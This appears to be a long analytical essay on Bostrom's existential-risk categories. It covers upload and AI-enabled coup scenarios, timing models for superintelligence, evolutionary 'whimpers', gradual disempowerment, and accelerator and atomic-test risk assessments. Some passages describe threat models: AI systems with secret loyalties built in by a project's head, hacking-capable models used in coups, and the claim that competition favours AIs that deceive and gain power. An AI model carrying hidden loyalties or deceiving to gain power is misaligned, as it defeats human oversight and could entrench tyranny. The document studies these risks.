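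Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes how a halt could happen without a fundamentalist movement. Governments might agree to a short pause in AI development and then keep renewing it, which he compares to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not today". This could happen without any one person being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, by which time others in the same position have replaced them. Bostrom also warns that the system needed to enforce a worldwide pause could push the future in a totalitarian direction. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless one country or international body had control.

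"Technological arrest" has no such mechanism. Bostrom gives it one sentence, which says that the transition to a posthuman world may be too hard. He later uses it to answer the charge that technology creates most existential risks, arguing that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding an existential disaster. This is true only because he defines a failure to develop as a disaster, so it should not reassure anyone who rejects that definition.

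### The "dysgenic" entry

The remaining crunch has aged worst. Bostrom suggests that an advanced civilization may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and he writes that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seem to have fewer children. If this continued for long enough, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", which he names *homo philoprogenitus*, "lover of many offspring".

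He then gives three reasons not to worry:

- IQ scores rose dramatically during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect, although researchers had not settled whether important mental abilities had improved as much.
- Parents might soon be able to use genetic engineering to choose traits for their children.
- Natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments will overtake it.

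Torres and other critics have connected the entry with eugenics, the movement that popularized the word "dysgenic." The scientific argument is also weak. Education tends to raise intellectual achievement and reduce the number of children people have, so high achievement and small families can go together without any genetic change. The Flynn effect happened too quickly for genes to explain it, which suggests that schooling, health and other conditions matter far more over the periods that concern Bostrom. He doesn't estimate how many talented people a civilization needs. By his own reasoning the process is too slow to matter, and nothing else in the paper depends on the entry.

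### One upload, or one small group

Two of the shrieks require no mistake in programming. In one, scientists learn to upload minds before they can build human-level AI. An upload enhances its own intelligence, then uses it to find further improvements. If this happens suddenly, the upload becomes superintelligent while everyone else remains at roughly human level, and it can prevent anyone else from uploading.

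A head start matters more the faster the upload improves. If its abilities doubled every month, it would be 64 times as capable as a rival that improved at the same rate but started six months later. If they doubled every year, it would be only 1.4 times as capable, and the rival might still be able to resist. The upload would also have to be selfish. It would begin with a human's values, and a generous person might let others follow.

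AI has advanced rapidly since 2002, while nobody has uploaded a human mind. The danger Bostrom describes under "repressive totalitarian global regime" is therefore more pressing than a takeover by an uploaded mind. In that scenario, a few people control the first superintelligence, choose its goals and use it to take over the world. The peculiar values of the superintelligence's owners or designers then shape the posthuman world.

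Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how such a group might seize power. At present even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and police, who can refuse to cooperate. Very capable AI could weaken this protection in three ways:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
2. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then trust, including military robots.
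3. A few people could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

The group might not need to defeat an army. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that a few people could disrupt important computer systems at a critical moment. As similar abilities spread, a coup would need fewer accomplices. But defenders could use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first.

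A coup in one country would still be far from a shriek. The new rulers would have to gain permanent control of the whole world, an outcome that writers on the long-term future call value lock-in. Past tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, the heirs quarrelled, the army mutinied or a foreign power invaded. A world regime run by loyal AI systems might avoid all of these. The systems would not age, their operators could keep exact copies to guard against gradual changes, and there would be no foreign power to invade, though the heirs might still quarrel over who commands the systems.

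This scenario also requires the superintelligence to do what its owners want. Better methods of controlling AI would therefore make this kind of takeover more feasible, though they would also make a badly programmed superintelligence less likely. Bostrom's 2026 paper adds that if governments paused AI development but exempted national security, development would move to the military, where there is less public oversight and the risk of a coup may be greater.

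### Delay as a disaster

Bostrom's oddest shriek is a future in which everything goes well, but too late for almost everyone now alive. In 2002 he left open whether a smooth transition eighty years away should therefore count as an existential disaster.

He returned to the question in 2026, by which time his figure for deaths had risen from 150,000 a day to 170,000. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once. Launching increases average life expectancy if

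(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the longer lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic model, it is worth waiting as long as another year reduces the danger of the launch by more than enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. With an initial risk of 50%, his formula gives these results:

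| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting achieves too little if safety research progresses very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it progresses very quickly. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest just after a system becomes capable enough to launch, because people can then study the actual system. His suggestion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach that point quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

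The same model can be applied to the eighty-year delay. On average, people now alive would live for about 35 of those years, and 13.5% of them would survive to the end:

35 + 0.135 × 1,400 ≈ 224 years

If a perfectly safe launch were possible today, postponing it for eighty years would reduce average life expectancy from 1,400 years to 224. This reduction is 84% of the loss that immediate extinction would cause. Under Greaves's definition, the delay would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

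Some people who care only about the living would still reject these gambles. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When he assumes that each added year of life is worth less than the last, the best waits before launch become somewhat longer. Age and health also matter, because an elderly or seriously ill person has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child has time to wait for a safer one.

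The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more fundamentally. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note introducing the online version, he says he had also planned to examine the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this out because the text was already so long.

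Including future generations could reverse the result. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if their lives count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes an existential disaster less likely. Sagan estimated that there could be 500 trillion future lives. The roughly 8 billion people alive today equal less than 0.002% of that number, so a very small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a delay that deprived everyone alive today of their chance of a posthuman life.

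## Evolution that erodes what people value

The 2002 paper devotes an appendix to the scenario in which evolution erodes what people value. Bostrom uses the term "hobbyists" for beings who spend some of their resources on things they value for their own sake. He argues that in a posthuman world, hobbyists might gradually lose ground to competitors who spend everything on work and growth, until little that people care about remains. This could happen without anyone wanting it, and there might be no specific date on which the disaster occurred.

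### The eleven steps

Bostrom offers the argument as a "suggestive narrative" in eleven steps and does not claim to prove it. The steps include facts, forecasts and assumptions.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evolution on Earth led from simple life to human beings, but this is weak evidence that it always leads upwards, because only planets where it did have observers | Point about evidence |
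| 2 | Humans are still evolving, but too slowly for anyone to see much change | Empirical |
| 3 | The main reason is that a human generation takes at least 15 years | Empirical |
| 4 | Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves in advance, so they could evolve much faster | Forecast |
| 5 | What people value may not be what is most productive, so hobbyists would be at a disadvantage | Assumption |
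| 6 | A group can be "outcompeted" by losing its share of the total or by losing what it has | Definition |
| 7 | With nearly perfect property rights, hobbyists would lose only their share | Follows from steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Without such rights, they might die out | Prediction from ecology |
| 9 | The only way to avoid this may be to change the conditions so that hobbyists can compete | Assumption |
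| 10 | This works only if everyone does it, which may require a singleton | Follows if rivals can overtake whoever does it alone |
| 11 | If no singleton forms, and evolution does not favour what people value, a whimper may result | Conditional conclusion |

Step 4 is partly true already. AI companies routinely run thousands of copies of one model, although people still decide which models to copy.

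The argument depends mostly on step 5. Bostrom uses "hobby" for any activity that is less than optimally productive, so play was not a hobby for early humans if it helped them survive. He worries that future conditions may reward different activities, perhaps ones that involve no consciousness. He gives no evidence that they will, and claims only that nothing guarantees they won't.

### Two senses of "outcompeted"

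Suppose that hobbyists and non-hobbyists begin with equal wealth. The non-hobbyists reinvest everything and grow continuously at 5% a year, while the hobbyists spend a little on their hobbies and grow at 4.5%. After t years, the hobbyists' share of the total is

share = e^(0.045t) / (e^(0.045t) + e^(0.05t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.005t))

| Years | Hobbyists' wealth compared with the start | Hobbyists' share |
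|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 90 times | 38% |
| 500 | 5.9 billion times | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 35 billion billion times | 0.7% |

After a thousand years the hobbyists are richer than ever in absolute terms, but they own less than a hundredth of everything. No real economy could grow like this for so long, because even a civilization that spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than exponential growth requires.

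Whether the hobbyists' loss of share is a whimper depends on what they could otherwise have had. If the faster group created its extra wealth from sources the hobbyists could never have used, the hobbyists have lost nothing. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, a companion paper to the appendix, Bostrom (2004) even allows that unconscious robots that owned property could be good for hobbyists, if the robots increased total wealth enough.

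But the reachable part of the universe is finite, so every star system the faster group claims is unavailable to the hobbyists. Suppose the two groups divided all of it in the proportions of the last row. If the faster group's lives were worthless, civilization would realize only 0.7% of its potential, which is clearly a whimper. If those lives were half as good as the hobbyists', it would realize about half, which would be hard to call a whimper.

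This assumes that the hobbyists can keep what they own, and Bostrom thinks property rights would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances. Without enforcement, the more productive group could rob the hobbyists in a single coup or many small assaults, or persuade governments to pass laws in its favour. Hobbyists could steal too, but they would be less productive, so he expects wealth to flow away from them overall. They might eventually die out, as a less efficient species tends to when it shares a niche with a more efficient one.

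Bostrom is less sure of this in the companion paper, because intelligent beings, unlike plants, can form alliances. A war over resources would probably not set all the hobbyists against everyone else. If advanced minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, some hobbyists might join the winning side and be safe afterwards. He considers this a wasteful and dangerous way to reach peace.

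### A rich world with nobody in it

Bostrom circulated a draft of the companion paper in May 2001. It argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that because evolution has produced minds, language and science, it will probably go on producing good things. He describes two futures in which life continues to become more complex and capable, but everything of value disappears.

In one scenario, uploads find that they can buy abilities instead of keeping them. An upload that rarely needs arithmetic rents it from a specialist company. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and then an executive module to examine its goals and run its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so competition rewards standardization. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out.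 The end result may be structures far more intelligent than any human being, none of them conscious. Such a world could be extremely rich, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom compares these structures to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings.

In the other future, the workers remain conscious but have no time for friendship, music or jokes. Success comes from endless repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

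Bostrom argues that the leisure and spare money many people have today, which make these futures seem remote, may be temporary. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. Populations have grown slowly because most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and because humans take a long time to have and raise children. Uploads would not have this biological limit and could double their numbers in days. No economy could grow that fast, so unless society restricted copying, average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of staying in existence.

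Bostrom says there is no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution leads to either future by default. That is enough to undermine the Panglossian view, but it doesn't establish how probable the whimper is, and he does not claim that either future is likely.

### Whether play and consciousness would still pay

One reason for optimism is that apparently useless behaviour is common in nature. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, so it reliably signals health. Dancing, poetry and expensive parties may have a similar function among people. If future beings also need to prove their qualities to one another, hobbies might survive because they signal those qualities.

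Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this:

- Many extravagant displays help animals attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying.
- Advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove themselves. Banks already look at a borrower's accounts rather than the borrower's watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.
- Some costly signals have little value in themselves. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, rival chiefs had large amounts of wealth destroyed in public.

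Bostrom also concedes to the optimists that the most efficient package of mental modules could be about the size of a human mind, since a mathematical module might work well only with a language module designed to fit it. It is unknown whether such a package would have to be conscious, because nobody has established what consciousness contributes to a brain's performance.

*When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk from December 2025, returns to this question by considering how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs. One reader of the LessWrong copy, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, took parts of it to suggest that competition might favour friendship, love, play and curiosity, but doubted this because AIs might merge or copy themselves. This is a serious problem for the optimistic view, because friendship is useful between separate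 individuals who need each other's help and may matter much less to identical copies.

### The race to colonize space

Bostrom mentions a related scenario in which competition uses up the resources of space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined colonists who land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. He assumed that nobody could enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis, so it would go to whoever arrived first. The rest follows from selection:

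1. Colonists differ in their values, and some care more than others about moving on quickly.
2. The fastest reach the unclaimed oases first, so their descendants come to dominate the frontier.
3. If the seeds from each frontier colony founded two new colonies on average, some descendants could accept fewer successors in return for more speed, and pull ahead.
4. The race therefore speeds up until each frontier colony founds only one successor on average, and nobody can go faster without dying out.

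At that point, if a colony launched a million seeds, typically only one would succeed. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

The resources that Hanson's colonists leave behind matter for Bostrom's purposes. Hanson was trying to explain why astronomers see so much unused matter and starlight if aliens have already passed this way. In his model, colonists ignore resources that cannot support rapid growth, so much of the commons would remain after they passed. Colonists who fell behind would probably hurry after the frontier instead of settling down, but only if they kept their ancestors' preferences. Hanson left slower waves of colonists with different preferences for later research, so his model does not show that the remaining resources would go to waste.

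The argument also needs enough generations for selection to work. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances and so pass through many generations. If probes could travel much farther in one journey, there would be few generations, and the first colonists' values would have less time to change.

### Saving first and enjoying later

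In the growth example, the hobbyists lose because they never stop spending on their hobbies. If they had reinvested everything for a thousand years, they too would have grown at 5%, and they would still own half of the total, to spend however they liked. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* credits earlier writers with this strategy, in which people with uncompetitive values compete as hard as everyone else and act on those values once they are safe.

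In a space race, such patience might be only a tiny disadvantage. Suppose a probe carried instructions to use its resources for happy lives after the race was over, and the extra data slowed it by one part in a trillion. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a rival without them. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

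The savers have to keep their values while they wait. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but Bostrom notes that learning and self-improvement might still change a mind in unpredicted ways. An upload could guard against this by giving a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse changes that the upload would not have approved of beforehand.

They also need a time when it is safe to stop competing. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that advanced civilizations may find star systems much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to hit precise targets from light years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. A reader commenting on a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and that ruthless expansion would therefore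 destroy perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. If attack turned out to be easier, the savers could never safely stop saving, and they would live much like the competitors they had hoped to outlast.

### Directed evolution under a singleton

Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards, which he calls directed evolution. A government could tax mental outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their own consciousness and interests. He prefers this to a ban because a tax would let outsourcing continue where it was most useful. Preventing ruthless competitors from arising would not be enough, because some people alive today would probably give up all leisure and copy themselves many times if they could.

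Bostrom doubts that private generosity would be enough. A million people might want hobbyists to exist in the distant future, but each could see that one contribution would make almost no difference, so they would spend their money on other things. The hobbyists would then disappear even though nobody wanted them to.

A single country could not solve the problem either, because it would give up some productivity and countries that did not would overtake it. A country that foresaw this might abandon its hobbyists in advance, so the damage could begin long before any defeat. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, with no outside competitors, could direct evolution for long. He thinks such a singleton could be quite unobtrusive, and might even be a widely shared moral code with its own means of enforcement.

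A singleton is useful because it has no competitors, but that would also make a bad one very hard to remove. Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton could increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny. Creating one to avoid a slow and uncertain disaster might therefore cause a quicker one. He leaves open whether anyone should promote a singleton now.

### Other ways to stop the process

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical precedent is agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy and less well nourished than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. After thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming, although no one had ever chosen that for humanity. (Many of the things people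 now value came later and depended on farming, so an unchosen future need not be a bad one.)

In Assadi's view, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If such a future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. For illustration, suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 50% chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 40% chance that defence then has no great advantage:

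0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%

Assadi does not defend any particular figures. The calculation is meant to show that anyone who dismisses the possibility needs to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

Cooperation is the least dangerous of the three, and technology might make it easier. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce one. But each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the machines. In a 2015 programming contest with an arms-control theme, the winner wrote inspection software that looked innocent but would accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

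*Beyond Existential Risk* is more optimistic. It argues that evolutionary forces are unlikely to make one kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand those forces and coordinate against them, neither of which Stone Age farmers could do. But understanding alone is not enough. As Bostrom points out in his discussion of nanotechnology, people predicted the nuclear arms race and it happened anyway. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that how future colonists behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". If people have to coordinate before colonists scatter across space, they may have little time to do it.

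### AI competition and gradual disempowerment

Bostrom's whimper starts after a posthuman civilization has arisen. More recent writers describe a similar process that could begin with ordinary companies and governments. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces would favour AI systems that replace people, deceive others and gain power.

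Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could be gradually disempowered even if no AI seeks power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed. The effects can reinforce one another, since those with economic power can use it to shape politics and culture.

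A company that keeps people in charge of decisions AI could make faster is in much the same position as one of Bostrom's hobbyists. It can choose to accept slower decisions, but it may then lose business to companies that don't. The two senses of "outcompeted" also apply here. People who owned shares in AI companies could become much richer while losing almost all of their role in running the world. How long they kept that wealth would depend on whether institutions that no longer needed them still protected their property.

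This version relies less on speculation about uploads than Bostrom's, but it still assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. People would also have many years to notice their loss of influence and pass laws against it, though by then they might have less power to do so.

Making AI do what its owners want would not necessarily help, since the owners would still be competing. Carlsmith discussed this in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, and gave a shorter version at a workshop. According to the notes in Schaeffer (2025), *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Carlsmith distinguished the expense and delay of making AI safe from the disadvantages that come from holding to one's values, such as refusing to break a moral rule for an advantage. Better engineering could reduce the expense and delay, but it would not help a competitor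 that loses because it refuses to do certain things. Bostrom wanted a singleton to solve this second problem.

### Conquest by aliens

The other whimper on Bostrom's list is slow conquest or destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization. Bostrom thinks humanity is very unlikely to encounter one any time soon. Aliens would limit what a singleton could achieve because, as Assadi notes, the problem of competition would return whenever civilizations from different planets met.

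## Whether trial and error can manage these risks

After a bridge collapses or an epidemic ends, people study what went wrong and try to do better next time. In section 2 of his 2002 paper, Bostrom argues that they cannot treat existential risks this way. He makes four points:

- Nobody gets a chance to learn from an existential disaster, so waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage cannot work. People need the foresight to anticipate new threats, and have to accept the economic and moral costs of acting early.
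- Institutions, moral norms and fears developed in response to other dangers. Nobody has ever seen an existential disaster, so people may not take the risk as seriously as they should.
- Reducing existential risk is a global public good, which markets may undersupply.
- The harm extends to future generations. How much this adds depends on whether, and how steeply, one discounts future benefits.

Only the first point is about trial and error in the strict sense, and it is partly true by definition. If people could recover from a disaster and use what they had learned, the disaster would not be existential. But they may still be able to learn something useful beforehand from experiments or smaller accidents.

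The second point is a psychological claim that could be wrong. Bostrom thinks people's fear is probably out of proportion to the threat, but later in the paper he calls the evidence on how people judge risks ambiguous.

The third point is economic and would hold even if people could learn by trial and error. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and is worth $10 billion to the world. A country that receives 5% of the benefit gains $500 million, so it has no selfish reason to pay for it alone. The same problem arises with ordinary pandemics and the ozone layer.

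The size of the stakes in the fourth point depends on the discount rate for future years, which is an ethical choice. If each year counts 1% less than the year before, the whole future is worth 100 times as much as the present year. At 0.1% it is worth 1,000 times as much, and without discounting its value is limited only by how long humanity lasts.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Trinity, the first atomic test, is a good case for examining the first point, because physicists had to decide whether it was safe without being able to try it first. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy from fusion would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

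J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, the two men decided that only further experiments could confirm that there was no danger. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalls working on the problem in 1942 and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

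Emil Konopinski later made more detailed calculations, which he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin summarized in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test. Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei collide and some of them fuse. Nobody had measured how often, so the physicists used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, every direct hit caused fusion, and each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought possible.
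2. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these, so the energy escapes.
3. The reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

They expressed the margin as a "safety factor":

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

A factor above 1 means that the reaction dies out. They found that the factor was above 1 at every temperature but fell as the air got hotter. The lowest figure in the abstract, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces, is about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

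The figure of 1.6 describes an extreme case that no bomb of the time could have produced. It assumes a temperature of 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke explain that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature the electrical repulsion between nitrogen nuclei makes fusion very rare. Even at 10 MeV, the physicists expected a further cooling effect to stop the reaction.

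The 1946 report ended by mentioning a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they did so less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the government wanted the measurement.

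It is unclear whether anyone ever calculated a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was never any chance at all. If the physicists had really accepted a risk of three in a million, then with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 the expected number of deaths would have been:

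0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945.

Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, based on what people knew at the time. By that standard, the risk was greatest in the summer of 1942, before anyone had done the calculations. If Bethe's account is right, the best-informed physicists had ruled out the danger well before the test. Compton, who had not seen Bethe's work, could reasonably have been less sure.

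The episode supports Bostrom's call for foresight, since the physicists identified the danger three years before the test and could not have learned from a mistake. It also shows how much people can find out without risking the disaster, because collisions between nitrogen nuclei could be measured without igniting the atmosphere. However, the physicists carried out the test before anyone had made those measurements.

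### Particle accelerators

Bostrom considers accelerator experiments the modern counterpart of the worry about igniting the atmosphere. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. When the physicist Frank Wilczek said publicly that one disaster scenario was "not plausible", journalists began asking about it. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the dangers.

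Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examine three possibilities:

- A tiny black hole forms and swallows the Earth.
- Empty space turns out not to be in its lowest-energy state, and a collision tips it into a lower one. The change spreads outwards at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.
- A collision makes a "strangelet", a lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

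They concluded that established physics ruled out all three. A strangelet, for instance, would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the collider could make them, and they were negatively charged, so that they attracted nuclei. Experts thought each of these conditions unlikely.

The physicists also used the cosmic-ray argument, which is that nature has already run similar experiments many times. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached the Earth by now, and RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. If none of the natural collisions changed the vacuum, the chance that the collider would do so is at most about:

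2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The evidence on strangelets comes from the Moon, where fast iron nuclei from space strike iron in the surface about 60 billion times a second. Roughly 10²⁸ of these collisions in five billion years have not destroyed the Moon.

One weakness is that a strangelet made by a natural collision on the Moon would be moving fast, and might be less likely to interact with surrounding matter than one made almost at rest in a collider. Another group of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions could drift into newly forming stars and make them explode, so the number of supernovae limits how often this happens. But a strangelet might decay before reaching a star and still last long enough to destroy the Earth if a collider made it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet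 production at RHIC*, found several such loopholes, though he added that they did not affect the theoretical reasons for thinking the collider safe. Jaffe and colleagues had also discussed some loopholes, and replied that the loopholes required very unlikely assumptions.

Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the other weakness, an observation selection effect, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). It most weakens the argument about the vacuum. The change would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and all observers would find that it had not yet reached them. The 10⁴⁷ harmless collisions are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. Distant stars are better evidence, because people on Earth could have survived to see them explode.

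Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's age. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other planets. They argued that if cosmic catastrophes were common, a typical observer would live on a planet that formed earlier. From this they inferred with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this does not follow. If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of surviving long enough for observers to evolve, so we cannot infer the rate from when a planet formed. The inference works only for catastrophes that would also have prevented planets from forming, such as a change in the vacuum. It does not cover a strangelet that consumes a single planet.

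### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation of a tiny risk has a more general problem, which is that the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a disaster as:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster:

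0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original figure smaller would hardly change the result. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider at CERN spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would create a disastrous black hole. With that number, the formula would still give one in a million.

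Ord and colleagues give good evidence that flawed arguments are common. By one estimate, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Their most striking example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Designers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had been right nine years earlier that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

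Accelerator reviews have contained errors too. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of a mistake overall. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the selection effect. Advances in string theory also undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that accelerators of the time could not make black holes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* quotes a paper that called RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt". Juries convict people of murder by that standard, and they are wrong far more often than once in a billion cases.

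The formula's weakest part is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because people usually have very little idea what that chance is. In the example above, changing only that number gives very different results.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

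Jaffe and colleagues would presumably favour the lower rows. They wrote that loopholes in the cosmic-ray argument, even if real, would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. This is fair, since a flaw in a safety argument does not make the experiment itself more dangerous. But Ord and colleagues want a separate argument for assigning such a low probability to disaster if the safety argument is flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the LHC's safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

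Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper, concluding that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong, a reader should still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

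One remedy is to use several independent arguments. A 2008 study of the LHC made three. It first argued that any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and only black holes that lost their charge quickly could be harmless when made by cosmic rays but dangerous when made at the LHC. Third, if they did lose their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before there was a danger.

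As another remedy, Bostrom suggested in 2002 a public watchdog with the power to commission independent reviews of hazardous experiments in advance, because existing reviews often relied on researchers with a personal stake in the experiments going ahead. At Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, the director chose the reviewers, and a delay could have helped CERN, a rival laboratory.

### What smaller disasters and near misses teach

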